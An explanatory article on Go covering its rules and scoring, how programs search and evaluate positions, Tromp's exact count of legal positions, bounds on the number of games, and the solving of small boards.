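# Go: the size of the game, AlphaGo and its successors, and the attacks that beat superhuman programs

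## The rules of Go and the ideas needed to follow a Go program

Go is a board game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 horizontal and 19 vertical lines. Each tries to control more of the board than the other. The rules are short, but the grid's 361 points allow about 2.08 × 10^170 legal positions, according to MathWorld's *Go*, so no computer can go through them all. Programs have still beaten the best human players since 2016. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents that lose to human amateurs but beat KataGo, at the time the strongest program available to the public. To understand these results, a reader needs to know the rules, a few concepts that players use, and roughly how a program chooses a move.

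### Stones, liberties and capture

The players put their stones on the intersections of the lines, called points, not in the squares. The board starts empty, and Black moves first. A stone stays where it was placed unless it is captured. Two points are adjacent if they are next to each other along a line; diagonal neighbours do not count. Stones of one colour that connect through adjacent points form a group, and an empty point adjacent to any of them is a liberty of the group. (The British Go Association's *How to Play* uses "string" for a connected set like this and keeps "group" for several strings close together.) A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group captures it and removes its stones from the board.

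Here is a capture about to happen on a 5×5 board. X is a black stone, O a white stone, and a dot an empty point.

```
5   . . . . .
4   . . X X .
3   . X O O .
2   . . X X .
1   . . . . .
    a b c d e
```

The white stones at c3 and d3 form one group. Black holds five of the six points next to it, so the group has one liberty left, at e3. This is called atari. If it is Black's turn, Black can play e3 and remove both white stones, which leaves c3 and d3 empty inside a ring of black stones. If it is White's turn, White can play e3. The group then has three stones and two liberties, e2 and e4, so Black cannot capture it on the next move. The black ring left by a capture consists of four groups, because stones that touch only diagonally are not connected, and White could capture each group separately.

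Suppose Black has made the capture, White puts a new stone on c3, Black plays elsewhere, and White adds another on d3. The two white stones now have no liberties and have captured nothing, which is called suicide. Most rule sets forbid suicide, but a few allow it, and White then loses the two stones. All of them clear the board in the same order after a move, removing first the opponent's groups without liberties and then the mover's own. A player may therefore place a stone on a point where it has no liberties if it captures something, because the capture opens a liberty for it.

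Go also restricts repetition. In some shapes, Black can capture a single white stone with a single black stone, and White could then immediately capture that black stone and restore the previous position, and so on forever. Players call this shape a ko. The ko rule bars the immediate recapture. White must first play elsewhere or pass, and Black may use the next turn to fill the gap. Longer cycles can also occur, for instance when three kos are open at once, and the simple ko rule does not prevent them. Under Japanese rules, according to the British Go Association's *Comparison of Some Go Rules*, such a game is declared void and normally replayed. The other remedy is superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position in the game. (A variant also takes account of whose turn it is, which hardly ever makes a difference.) Since the number of positions is finite and none may recur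 under superko, every game must end.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Black moves first, which the British Go Association estimates is worth about seven points, so White receives compensation, called komi, at the final count. Komi usually includes a half point, such as 6.5 or 7.5, which rules out ties. When the players are of unequal strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with two to nine handicap stones on the board, and White then moves first. The number of stones is the difference between the two players' grades, so a handicap also measures the gap in their strength.

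### Eyes, life and death

A group that the opponent has surrounded from outside can still be safe. In the next diagram White has closed off Black completely.

```
4   . . . . .
3   O O O O .
2   X X X X O
1   . X . X O
    a b c d e
```

The six black stones are one group with two liberties, a1 and c1, each an enclosed space called an eye. White must fill both points to capture the group, but can place only one stone at a time. A white stone on a1 would have no liberties and would capture nothing, because Black still has c1, so the move is suicide. The same is true at c1. Even where the rules permit suicide, superko bars this move, because removing the lone stone would restore the previous position. The group is therefore permanently safe, or alive. One eye would not be enough to keep it safe. If Black filled a1, c1 would be the group's last liberty, and White could play there and capture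 all seven stones, because the opponent's stones come off first.

An eye can be larger than one point. A group is alive if its owner can make two eyes whatever the opponent does, even if those eyes are not yet finished. Two opposing groups that each lack two eyes can also both survive in a standoff called seki. They share liberties that neither player can safely fill, because the first player to fill one would have their group captured.

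A dead group is one that cannot escape capture but has not yet been captured. It is cut off, has no room for two eyes, and is surrounded by safe groups, though it may still have several liberties. Good players leave it on the board until the end of the game, since capturing it sooner would waste moves they could use elsewhere. Anyone can check a capture by counting liberties, but calling a group dead is a prediction about how play would go, and both people and programs can get it wrong.

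### Scoring by agreement and scoring by the letter

Human players make this prediction part of the scoring. After two passes, they agree on which stones are dead. The American Go Association's *Official AGA Rules of Go* (1991) define these as stones that both players agree could not escape capture if the game went on. The players remove the dead stones and count the score. If they disagree about which stones are dead, they resume play until it is clear.

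*The Japanese Rules* (1989) of the Nihon Ki-in, Japan's main Go association, depend more heavily on agreement. They use territory scoring, in which a player counts the empty points surrounded by their live stones, plus prisoners. A player who fills in that territory to capture a dead group loses a point for each such move. Requiring the capture would therefore be unfair, so the players remove dead stones without further play. Chinese-style rules use area scoring, in which a player counts the points their stones occupy plus the empty points they surround. An extra move inside one's own area then does not change the score. The two methods usually give results within a point of each other.

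A program playing millions of games against itself can't discuss which stones are dead, so programmers favour rules that don't require that judgement. Tromp and Taylor's *The game of Go* states such a rule set in ten short rules. Its central definition is that a point *reaches* a colour if a path of adjacent points, all in the same state as the starting point, leads from it to a point of that colour. A group has no liberties if its stones do not reach an empty point. A player's score is the number of points of the player's colour, plus the number of empty points that reach only that colour. The game ends after two consecutive passes, suicide is legal, and superko applies. An optional clause lets human players agree on dead stones, but under the basic rules every stone still on the board counts towards its player's score.

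How much this can matter is plain from a tiny example in the University of Alberta's *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained*:

```
2   O X .
1   . X .
    a b c
```

If both players pass now, Black has two stones and two empty points, c1 and c2, that reach only black. White has one stone. The empty point a1 reaches both colours and counts for neither, so Black wins by 4 to 1, a margin of three. But the white stone is dead, because Black can capture it by playing a1 and White can't prevent this. Two people who agreed on that would remove the stone and give Black all six points. With a komi of 3.5, Black wins by 2.5 if the players score by agreement. If the count is literal and Black passes before making the capture, Black loses by half a point, even with a perfect understanding of the position.

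In their matches with KataGo, Wang and colleagues used a slightly softened version of the rules. Before the count, the computer removes stones that lie within an opposing group's *pass-alive* area. Under the rules that KataGo implements, a group is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even if its owner always passed. The black group with eyes at a1 and c1 is pass-alive. This change spares a program some pointless moves, but only where the surrounding group is pass-alive. Everywhere else, a program must capture a dead group to get the points under it.

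### Searching ahead and judging at sight

Go has no dice and no hidden cards, so in principle a player could work out the right move by pure calculation. Take a position and draw a branch for each legal move, from each resulting position a branch for each legal reply, and so on until every line reaches a finished game. The result is the game tree. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described how to work backwards through such a tree. Score a finished game +1 if White has won, −1 if Black has won and 0 for a draw. The value V of any other position P then follows from the positions one move later:

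- if it is White's turn, V(P) is the highest value among the positions White can move to;
- if it is Black's turn, V(P) is the lowest value among the positions Black can move to.

The minimax value of a position is the result when both sides play perfectly. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) calls it the optimal value function. A game is solved when somebody has proved the value of its starting position. Because superko makes the legal moves in Go depend on what has happened before, each place in the tree strictly stands for a position together with whose turn it is and the history of the game.

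The tree is too large to search to the end. Shannon estimated that even chess has 10^120 lines of play, which a machine checking one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to finish, and Go is far larger. A program therefore looks only a few moves ahead, uses a formula called an evaluation function to estimate a score for each position where it stops, and carries those estimates back by the same rule of highest and lowest. In Shannon's illustration, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine positions to score. Black's best replies hold White to +1 after the first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third. White should choose the first, even if one of the others would lead to a much better position if Black blundered.

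Search and evaluation can substitute for each other. A program that could search the whole game tree would need only the rules for scoring finished games, not an evaluation function. If it had a perfect evaluation function, it would need hardly any search, because it could try each legal move and choose the one with the best score. Perfect evaluation functions exist for some simple games, such as Nim, in which players take turns removing matches from one of several piles and whoever takes the last match wins. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. A program can therefore tell, without trying any moves, that piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches (01, 10 and 11) are lost for the player about to move.

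Shannon evaluated chess positions with a rough formula that gave nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement. It works fairly well in quiet positions but badly in the middle of an exchange, when one side may be a queen ahead for only one move. Counting material works even less well in Go, because all the stones are alike and a stone's value depends on whether its group will live, which may depend on a fight that has not yet begun. On the 5×5 board above, a count of stones includes two White stones that Black can remove immediately. Searching one move ahead exposes that mistake, but when a group's fate takes forty moves to settle, a short search is not enough, and the program has to judge the group from the current position.

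Modern Go programs get that judgement from a neural network, a long formula that turns an input (the stones on the board) into an output (say, the chance that Black will win). The formula contains a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training, without anyone writing knowledge of Go into them by hand. In training, a computer runs the network on an example, compares the output with the desired answer, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over a very large number of examples.

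KataGo's network, as Wang and colleagues describe it, has two main outputs, a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Training adjusts the move probabilities towards the choices the program made after searching, and the winning estimate towards the actual results of its games. The network's outputs can therefore substitute for some search because they are based on searches the program did earlier, in other positions. During play, KataGo searches again using Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a small part of the game tree one position at a time and uses the network's outputs to choose which moves to explore. The winning chance at the end of each branch is still an estimate, not a minimax value. If the network evaluates a dead group as alive, more search will correct the error only if it reaches positions where the network's evaluation changes or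 where the stones are actually captured.

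## Counting the positions and the games, 1972 to 2016

Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, so there are 3^361 possible arrangements, about 1.74 × 10^172. Nearly all of them are illegal because they contain a group without a liberty. On 20 January 2016 John Tromp, a Dutch computer scientist, found the exact number of legal arrangements, which has 171 digits and is about 2.08 × 10^170, or 1.2% of the total.

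Earlier estimates had come close to this number. Beeler, Gosper and Schroeppel (1972), in *HAKMEM*, a collection of problems and programming ideas from MIT's AI laboratory, listed proposed computer programs in order of running time. Solving checkers, with an estimated 10^12 positions and a year of computing, was the last one they thought feasible. The list continued with Hex on large boards, then chess with 10^40 positions, and finally Go with "about 10^170", for which they gave no derivation. In 1992 Achim Flammenkamp posted a much closer figure, 2.089 × 10^170, to an online newsgroup. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, the paper that sets out the exact method, report that he got it by simulation.

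### Why so few arrangements are legal

On a 2×2 board the whole count fits in a small table. Four points with three states each give 3^4 = 81 arrangements.

| Stones on the board | Arrangements | Illegal | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 3 | 32 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 81 | 24 | 57 |

The 16 full boards are illegal because they have no empty point, and so no liberties. With one or two stones, every stone has an empty point next to it. Three stones are the only case that needs care:

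```
2   O .
1   X O
    a b
```

Both white stones touch the empty point b2. The black stone at a1 doesn't, and since both its neighbours are white, it has no liberty. If either neighbour were black, a1 would share that stone's liberty and the position would be legal. The empty point can be any of the four and the trapped stone can be either colour, so there are eight illegal arrangements of this kind, which leaves 57 legal ones.

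On larger boards, most illegal arrangements also contain a single stone surrounded by opposing stones. If each point is equally likely to be empty, black or white, an interior point holds a stone with probability 2/3, and its four neighbours all have the other colour with probability (1/3)^4, so the chance of a trapped single stone is 2/243, or 0.8%. On the edge, where a point has three neighbours, the chance is 2/81, and in a corner it is 2/27. A 19×19 board has 289 interior points, 68 edge points and 4 corners, so a random arrangement contains about 4.35 trapped single stones on average. If these occurred independently, the chance of having none would be e^−4.35, about 1.3%. The exact share of legal arrangements is a little lower because larger groups can also run out of liberties.

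| Board | Arrangements | Legal positions | Share legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 19,683 | 12,675 | 64.4% |
| 5×5 | 8.47 × 10^11 | 4.14 × 10^11 | 48.9% |
| 9×9 | 4.43 × 10^38 | 1.04 × 10^38 | 23.4% |
| 13×13 | 4.30 × 10^80 | 3.72 × 10^79 | 8.7% |
| 19×19 | 1.74 × 10^172 | 2.08 × 10^170 | 1.2% |

In these figures, a position and its mirror image count as two. A square board has eight rotations and reflections, and swapping the colours doubles that, so the number of essentially different positions is about a sixteenth of the total, or 1.3 × 10^169. Positions that differ only in whose turn it is or in the moves that led to them count as one. The total also includes many positions that no sensible game would produce, since a typical legal position has roughly 120 black stones, 120 white stones and 120 empty points, scattered more or less at random.

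Nobody has an exact count of chess positions, because it can be very hard to tell whether a given position could have arisen in a game. Tromp and Farnebäck cite an upper bound of 4.5 × 10^46, less than half the number of legal Go positions on a 10×10 board.

### Sweeping the board

The obvious way to count legal positions is to generate every arrangement of stones and test whether it is legal. Several people wrote programs that did this in 1994. The largest board with a published result was 4×5, which has 1,840,058,693 legal positions. A 5×5 board would have taken about a week, and a 6×6 board more than 10,000 times as long.

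The method that replaced brute force goes through the board one point at a time and never looks back at the whole of what it has filled in. Les Fables described it in a newsgroup in January 2000, and Eric Boesch found it independently in 2005. Gunnar Farnebäck wrote the first program for it without bugs two days after Boesch's post. It is easiest to follow on a board that is a single line of points. Fill the line from left to right, and at each stage sort the arrangements by their last point, which can be

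- empty;
- a stone whose group has a liberty;
- a stone whose group has no liberty yet, but could still get one from the right.

Nothing else about the arrangement affects what can come next. An empty point can follow any of the three, and it gives a waiting group its liberty. A stone of either colour has a liberty if it follows an empty point. If it follows a stone with a liberty, it shares that liberty when the colours match and waits for one when they differ. If it follows a waiting stone of the same colour, it waits too. If it follows a waiting stone of the other colour, the earlier stone can never get a liberty, so the program drops that arrangement. Each row of the following table can therefore be calculated from the row above with a few additions.

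| Points filled | Last point empty | Last stone has a liberty | Last stone is waiting | Legal if the board ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 15 |
| 4 | 19 | 22 | 12 | 41 |

In the third row, for instance, 7 = 3 + 2 + 2, 8 = 2 × 3 + 2, and 4 = 2 + 2. The last column adds the first two counts and leaves out the waiting stones, because no points remain at the end of the board to give them a liberty. A line of a hundred points has about 5 × 10^47 arrangements, but this procedure counts the legal ones in a hundred short steps.

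On a real board the program fills one column after another, from top to bottom. Instead of a single last point it has to remember a whole border, the most recently filled point in each row. Tromp and Farnebäck call what it remembers the border state. This consists of the colour of each border point, whether each border stone has a liberty, and which of the stones without liberties belong to the same group. The third item is necessary because stones can connect behind the border:

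```
3   X X ?
2   X O ?
1   X X ?
    a b c
```

Columns a and b are full, and column c has not been filled yet. The black stones at b3 and b1 look separate when viewed from the right, but they connect through column a, so an empty point at c1 would give both a liberty. A program that did not record this connection would wrongly reject a board with c1 and c2 empty and a white stone on c3. Of the 27 ways to fill column c, 13 give a legal position. The same 13 would work for any filled columns to the left, however many, that had this border state, so the program can store one number for the whole class.

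A board 19 points high has up to 363 billion border states, counting a state and its colour-reversed twin as one. At each of the 361 points, the program takes every state with its count, tries an empty point, a black stone and a white stone, and adds the count to the total for each resulting state. After the last point, the answer is the sum of the counts for all states without waiting stones. The run takes about 10^15 of these updates, where brute force would need 10^172 tests. Going from 18×18 to 19×19 multiplies the number of arrangements by 3^37, about 4.5 × 10^17, but multiplies the program's work by only about five.

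### Nine remainders and 250,000 hours

The 19×19 count needed five times the work of an 18×18 count, and that much computing power was still hard to find. By the end of 2005 the method had reached 16×16. *Counting Go* (2006), a January post on the blog Computational Complexity, included an appeal for a server with ten terabytes of free disk space. The 17×17 result followed that August, after more than 8,000 processor-hours in Amsterdam. The 18×18 count was not finished until March 2015, on a computing cluster at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton that the astrophysicist Piet Hut had offered Tromp.

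Storage was one of the main difficulties. The final count is 566 bits long, and keeping numbers of that length for 363 billion states would take some 26 terabytes. Michal Koucký, who worked with Tromp on the larger boards, suggested storing remainders instead. Each run of the program divides every count by a fixed number just below 2^64 and keeps only the remainder, which fits into eight bytes. Runs with different divisors are independent, and by the Chinese remainder theorem their remainders together determine the full count, provided the divisors have no common factors and their product exceeds the count. For example, the 2×2 count is 57, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7 and 2 when divided by 11. No other number from 0 to 76 leaves both remainders.

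Nine runs were enough for the full board. Tromp (2016) reports in *The Number of Legal Go Positions* that they lasted from 9 March to 26 December 2015, on machines at the Institute, at a second research centre in Princeton and in a commercial cloud. They used more than 250,000 processor-hours and moved 30 petabytes to and from disk. Delays in transferring log files held up the last step, combining the nine remainders, until 20 January 2016.

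A computation of this size gives hardware plenty of chances to corrupt a number, so the software checks itself. Every partial arrangement has exactly three continuations, so the totals after each step, including the arrangements the program has just dropped, must equal three times the totals before it. An error in a single remainder would also throw the recombined number far off, and it would then disagree with an approximation that Tromp and Farnebäck had derived from smaller boards. For a board of m by n points the approximation is

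L(m, n) ≈ 0.8506 × 0.9655^(m+n) × 2.9757^(mn).

The last factor matters most. If every arrangement were legal, each extra point would multiply the count by 3. The requirement that groups have liberties lowers this to about 2.9757, a loss of 0.81% per point. That is close to the 2/243 (0.82%) chance that a given interior point in a random arrangement holds a trapped single stone. The middle factor corrects for the edges, where stones are easier to trap. Tromp and Farnebäck proved that the growth per point approaches a fixed value as boards get larger. The full formula depends on an unproved conjecture about how fast the errors shrink, but on a 13×13 board it agrees with the exact count to about 12 digits.

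Anyone who doubts the result can check it in part by doing one more run with a new divisor. *John Tromp and the Big Numbers of Go* (Shotwell, 2016) reports that this would take a few months on a server with 15 terabytes of fast disk and 192 gigabytes of memory.

### From positions to games

A position is one arrangement of stones on the board, and a game is a sequence of positions. Even on tiny boards, there are far more possible games than positions. Tromp and Farnebäck count every sequence of moves allowed under superko with suicide legal, including sequences of bad moves.

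A board of two points has five legal positions, the empty board and four with one stone, but allows nine games. In one game, both players pass immediately. In four others, Black or White places a stone on either point (White can place the first stone if Black passes), and the players stop there. In the remaining four, the opponent then takes the other point and captures the stone, after which the game is over because every move would restore an earlier position. A line of three points has 15 positions and 907 games, and a line of four has 41 positions and 2,098,407,841 games.

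The 2×2 board has only 57 positions but 386,356,909,593 possible games, because captures empty points that the players can fill again in a different order. A game can go on until every remaining move would repeat an earlier position. Exact counts stop at about this board size. For the 3×3 board, Tromp and Farnebäck could only give an estimate, a number with roughly 1,100 digits.

For 19×19 they proved upper and lower bounds on the number of games. The upper bound follows from superko, which limits a game to visiting each of the 2.08 × 10^170 legal positions at most once. A typical position has about 240 possible moves, counting both colours, and the average is below 361. The number of games is therefore at most 361^(2.08 × 10^170), which is less than 10^(10^171).

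For the lower limit, they constructed a family of games that never repeat a position. They divided the board into a connected region of 103 points for Black, another of 103 for White, and 155 remaining points that each touch both regions. Those 155 points act as the digits of a binary counter that runs through all 2^155 patterns, changing one digit at a time. Black plays the moves that switch digits on. When the next step is to switch one off, White fills the white region, captures all the black stones and takes over until a digit has to be switched on again. The player filling a region can do so in any order, which gives 103! possibilities each time, and this happens 2^154 times. This family alone contains more than 10^(10^48) games, each lasting more than 10^48 moves.

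Walraet (2016), in *A Googolplex of Go Games*, made far better use of the board. The stones on one half encode a number that has not occurred before. As long as they stay in place, anything may happen on the other half without repeating an earlier position, and a few points in the centre show which half is currently fixed. This gives games of about 10^51 moves. Walraet then ran a smaller copy of the scheme inside the free half, and a still smaller one inside the corners of that. Finally, he let each point carry three values instead of two, and used the known counts of legal positions on small boards to work out how many patterns were available. His draft of January 2016 gives 10^(10^104.77) games, the longest of them with at least 9.6 × 10^104 moves. In the version published under the same title, Walraet and Tromp (2016) claim the rounder figure of a googolplex, 10^(10^100), which is safer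 to quote.

The gap between the upper and lower limits on the number of games is still vast, and even closing it would not let anyone write out the exact number. John Tromp pointed out on a mailing list for Go programmers that the number has more than 10^100 digits, too many to write down in the known universe.

### The figure of 10^360

Most accounts of Go give a much smaller number of games, about 10^360. The figure comes from a simple formula in Allis's 1994 doctoral thesis, *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*. If a player has an average of b moves to choose from each turn and a game lasts d turns, there are about b^d possible games. Allis assumed 250 choices and 150 turns for games between experts, and 250^150 is about 10^360.

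This is an estimate of how many lines of play a program would face if it looked at every move to the depth of an ordinary game. The first few moves are easy to check. MathWorld gives exact counts of 362 ways to start a game with at most one move, 130,683 with at most two and 47,046,243 with at most three, so each early move multiplies the total by about 360. This factor falls as the board fills up.

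The exponent depends heavily on the assumed length of a game. Professional games average about 211 moves, and 250 choices at each move gives 10^506 games. Walraet mentions another common estimate of 10^800, which assumes 400 moves with 100 choices at each. All these estimates leave out the extremely long games that make up nearly all of the googolplex.

The figure b^d is also larger than the number of positions, because the same stones can go down in many different orders. After 150 moves without a capture there are 75 stones of each colour on the board, and the players could have placed them in up to 75! × 75! orders, or 6 × 10^218, each a separate branch of the tree. A program that recognises a position it has already reached can merge those branches, so the 10^170 positions are a better guide than the 10^360 lines to the work exhaustive analysis would take.

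Tromp's rough estimate for the smallest game tree that would prove the result of perfect play is at most 200^181, or about 10^416. He puts the full tree at 200^361, or about 10^831. The proof tree's exponent is about half as large because a proof needs only one good move at each of the winner's turns. Both figures assume that perfect play never requires a game of more than 361 moves, which is plausible but unproved.

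### The energy needed to visit every position

Even the smaller number, 2.08 × 10^170, is beyond any computer that could exist, and physics gives a way to say by how much. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information at temperature T costs at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. Suppose a computer goes through the legal positions one at a time and erases a single bit for each, which is far less than it would need in order to learn anything about them. Suppose also that it runs at 3 K, close to the temperature of empty space. Then

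- the cost per position is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 3 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10^−23 joules;
- the cost for all positions is about 6 × 10^147 joules.

The ordinary matter in the observable universe has a mass of very roughly 10^53 kilograms. Converting all of it into energy would yield about 10^70 joules, which falls short by a factor of more than 10^77. Skipping mirror images and colour swaps would reduce the energy needed by only a factor of 16.

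Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid this minimum energy use, but it would still have to take 10^170 steps. A table with an entry for every position couldn't be built either, since the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms and each would have to store some 10^90 entries.

Go has too many positions to enumerate, but a program can still play it well, because a network can judge positions without storing an entry for each. A proof could also solve the game without visiting every position. Tromp counted all 2.08 × 10^170 positions exactly in under a year because positions with the same border could share a calculation. When a member of the programmers' mailing list asked what players and programmers could learn from the count, Tromp (2016), in *Number of Go positions computed at last*, replied "Zip. Nada."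 and added that it was almost entirely unrelated to the difficulty of solving the game. Nim with 361 piles of at most two matches each, for example, has 3^361 positions, the same as the number of ways to fill a Go board, yet a player can play it perfectly by checking whether the number of ones in each of two columns of binary digits is odd or even.

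## Programs before AlphaGo, 1968 to 2015

In 1968 Albert Zobrist, at the University of Wisconsin, wrote the first program that could play a whole game of Go. It could beat people who had just learned the rules. Progress was then slow. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, the best Go programs still couldn't challenge a decent amateur, according to *The Mystery of Go, the Ancient Game That Computers Still Can't Win* (2014). Deep Blue combined the two parts of Shannon's 1950 design, search and an evaluation function, both of which are harder to build for Go.

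### The search that worked in chess

Chess programs save most of their effort with alpha-beta pruning, which gives the same answer as Shannon's procedure but skips lines that can't affect it. In Shannon's illustration of three moves with three replies each, the program scores all three replies to the first move and finds that the move guarantees White +1. Suppose the first reply it checks to the second move is the one that holds White to −7. It can then skip the other two, because Black already has a reply that makes this move worse for White than the first. If the same happens with the third move, the program scores five positions instead of nine. With b moves per turn and a search d moves deep (d even), the best case is 2b^(d/2) − 1 positions instead of b^d. A program gets close to this only if it usually tries the best move first.

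By the usual estimates, a player has an average of 35 possible moves per turn in chess and 250 in Go. To look ten moves ahead, a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search must examine about 100 million positions in chess and 2 trillion in Go, almost 20,000 times as many.

The size of the game can't fully explain why chess methods failed at Go. Coulom pointed out in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006) that Go on a 9×9 board has fewer legal positions than chess and about as many moves per turn, yet chess methods still failed to produce a program that could beat experienced players. The larger problem was evaluating positions. A chess program can follow a series of captures until the position is quiet and then count the pieces. Go positions are seldom quiet in this sense, because even when nobody can capture anything on the next move, the fate of several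 groups may be undecided and may depend on stones on the far side of the board.

### Ladders

The simplest case of this dependence is the ladder, a chase that beginners learn in their first lessons.

```
7   . . . . . . .
6   . . . . . . .
5   . . . . . . .
4   . . . . . . .
3   . X O . . . .
2   . . X X . . .
1   . . . . . . .
    a b c d e f g
```

Black plays c4, which leaves the white stone one liberty, at d3. White extends to d3 and has two liberties, d4 and e3. Black takes e3, White extends to d4, Black takes d5, White extends to e4, and the stones form a staircase up the board. Each extension gives White a second liberty, which Black immediately removes. The remaining moves are Black f4, White e5, Black e6, White f5, Black g5, White f6, Black f7 and White g6. White has reached the edge, and Black captures eight stones by playing g7.

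If a white stone had been on f6 from the start, the chased stones would connect to it when White reached f5. They would then have three liberties, so Black couldn't put them in atari again. Black's stones would be in trouble because they are scattered on both sides of the staircase. A white stone at c5, for instance, would put both c4 and d5 in atari. The stone on f6 therefore changes Black's first move, c4, from excellent to disastrous.

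On a 19×19 board the same chase takes 63 moves and ends with 32 stones captured, and the stone that decides it can be in the opposite corner. A formula that looks only at the stones around c3 gives the same value in both cases, and a search of ten moves in every direction won't find the difference either.

A search limited to the moves that matter can settle a ladder quickly, since Black has only two ways to give atari at each turn and White has one way to escape. Programmers wrote special routines for this. Using the result in the rest of the game is harder, because White can place a stone on the ladder's path that also threatens something in the far corner. Black can answer only one of the two threats, so a program can't judge the corners separately. Most fights over a group's life are less forced than a ladder and depend on the rest of the board in the same way. Ladders remained a weak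 point even after programs had overtaken people. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025) mention in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* that ELF OpenGo, a superhuman program from Facebook, often mishandled them.

### Solving small boards

On a small enough board, a program can search every necessary line to the end without estimates. A game is weakly solved when somebody has found a strategy that guarantees the value of the starting position, and strongly solved when somebody has done this for every legal position. A weak solution takes far less work because it needs only one good move at each of the winner's turns, as in Tromp's estimate for 19×19, and leaves out positions that the winner's strategy avoids. A proof d moves deep therefore has roughly b^(d/2) lines.

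Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, far more than the 10^12 that *HAKMEM* assumed in 1972. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta proved that perfect play leads to a draw, and needed to examine only about 10^14 positions, or one in five million, to do so. The group stored the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, and searched forward from the start of the game until the lines of play reached stored positions.

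Go has no comparable endgame table, because the board fills up instead of emptying, so solvers rely on rules for recognising groups and territory that are permanently safe. Thorp and Walden studied boards up to 3×4 in 1972, and Sei and Kawashima solved 4×4 in 2000. Erik van der Werf and colleagues solved 5×5 in 2003 with the program MIGOS. Black opens in the centre and wins all 25 points. *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards* (van der Werf and Winands, 2009) extended this to most boards of up to 30 points. The improved program solved 5×5 in 14 minutes with 603 million visits to positions, about one for every 700 legal positions on that board.

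They also found that people had misjudged several of these boards. The table gives Black's winning margin without komi.

| Board | Earlier human analysis | MIGOS, 2009 | With superko, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×7 | 5 | 21 | 21 |
| 4×6 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 4×7 | 4 | 28 | 12 |
| 5×6 | 0 or 2 | 4 | 4 |

On the 3×7 board, the program also found a five-point win fairly quickly, at a depth of 23 moves. It found a win of the whole board only at a depth of 39, with no improvement at the depths in between. A search stopped between those depths would have given no sign that a better result existed.

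The last column comes from *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026). MIGOS used a simple ko rule with special provisions for longer cycles, because superko makes solving much harder. Solvers save much work by storing the result of each position and reusing it when they reach the same stones by another route. Under superko the result may depend on the route, since an earlier position can make a crucial capture illegal. Superko raised the time MIGOS needed for 4×4 from a few seconds to 1.1 hours. *Expected Work Search* (Randall, Müller and colleagues, 2024) was the first to solve 5×5 with superko, in a little over five hours. Kharma and Schintke did it in 16 minutes with the same number of parallel processes, though on faster hardware. They proved that, apart from a few cases that are easy to check, a stored win remains valid on a new route unless the winner would have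 to recreate an earlier position. Repetitions by the loser don't matter, because banning them only removes options from the loser. Using this result reduced the search on 3×7 from 664 billion steps to 112 million.

The value of 4×7 fell from 28 to 12 because the two results use different rules for passing during a ko, and each value is correct under its own rules. In one line of play, White captures a stone and superko forbids Black from recapturing, while every other move would put Black's own group in atari. Black has to pass, White passes too, and the game ends with White's group still on the board. Under the MIGOS rules, Black's pass lifts the ban, so Black can recapture and kill the group.

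Kharma and Schintke have now solved every board of 4 to 30 points that is no more than 18 points long. The largest are 5×6, 3×10 and 2×15, and the largest square is still 5×5. They estimate that 6×6 would take at least 10^14 steps, or about 50 days on their 192-thread machine, and describe it as out of reach without a better method. People have claimed solutions for larger boards, including 7×7, but no program has confirmed them, and the table gives reason to be cautious about such claims. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) still treats even a simplified 7×7 game as an open research problem. In that game, Black starts with two stones and White wins by making a single living group.

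The work needed to solve a board grows about tenfold for every two or three points added. If that rate continued up to 361 points, solving 19×19 would take at least 10^110 times as long as 5×6. All anyone has proved about the value of the full board is that White can't force a win without komi. If White had a winning strategy, Black could pass on the first move and use it, and the best White could do would be to pass as well and tie.

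### What the complexity theorems cover

Theorists have also asked how fast the difficulty of Go grows with the size of the board. Lichtenstein and Sipser proved in *GO is Polynomial-Space Hard* (1980) that deciding who wins from an arbitrary position on an n×n board is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as difficult as any problem in this class, and most computer scientists believe that the time needed to solve such problems grows faster than any fixed power of their size.

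Lichtenstein and Sipser's proof turns logical formulas into Go positions. The formulas have the form "there is a value of a such that for every value of b there is a value of c such that ...", in which the alternation between "there is" and "for every" resembles two players taking turns. In each position, Black has almost surrounded an enormous white group whose only way out is through a network of narrow corridors. Black chooses the direction at some junctions and White at others, and a player who departs from the expected moves loses within a few turns. Black can capture the white group exactly when the formula is true, so a program that could judge every Go position quickly could also judge every such formula quickly.

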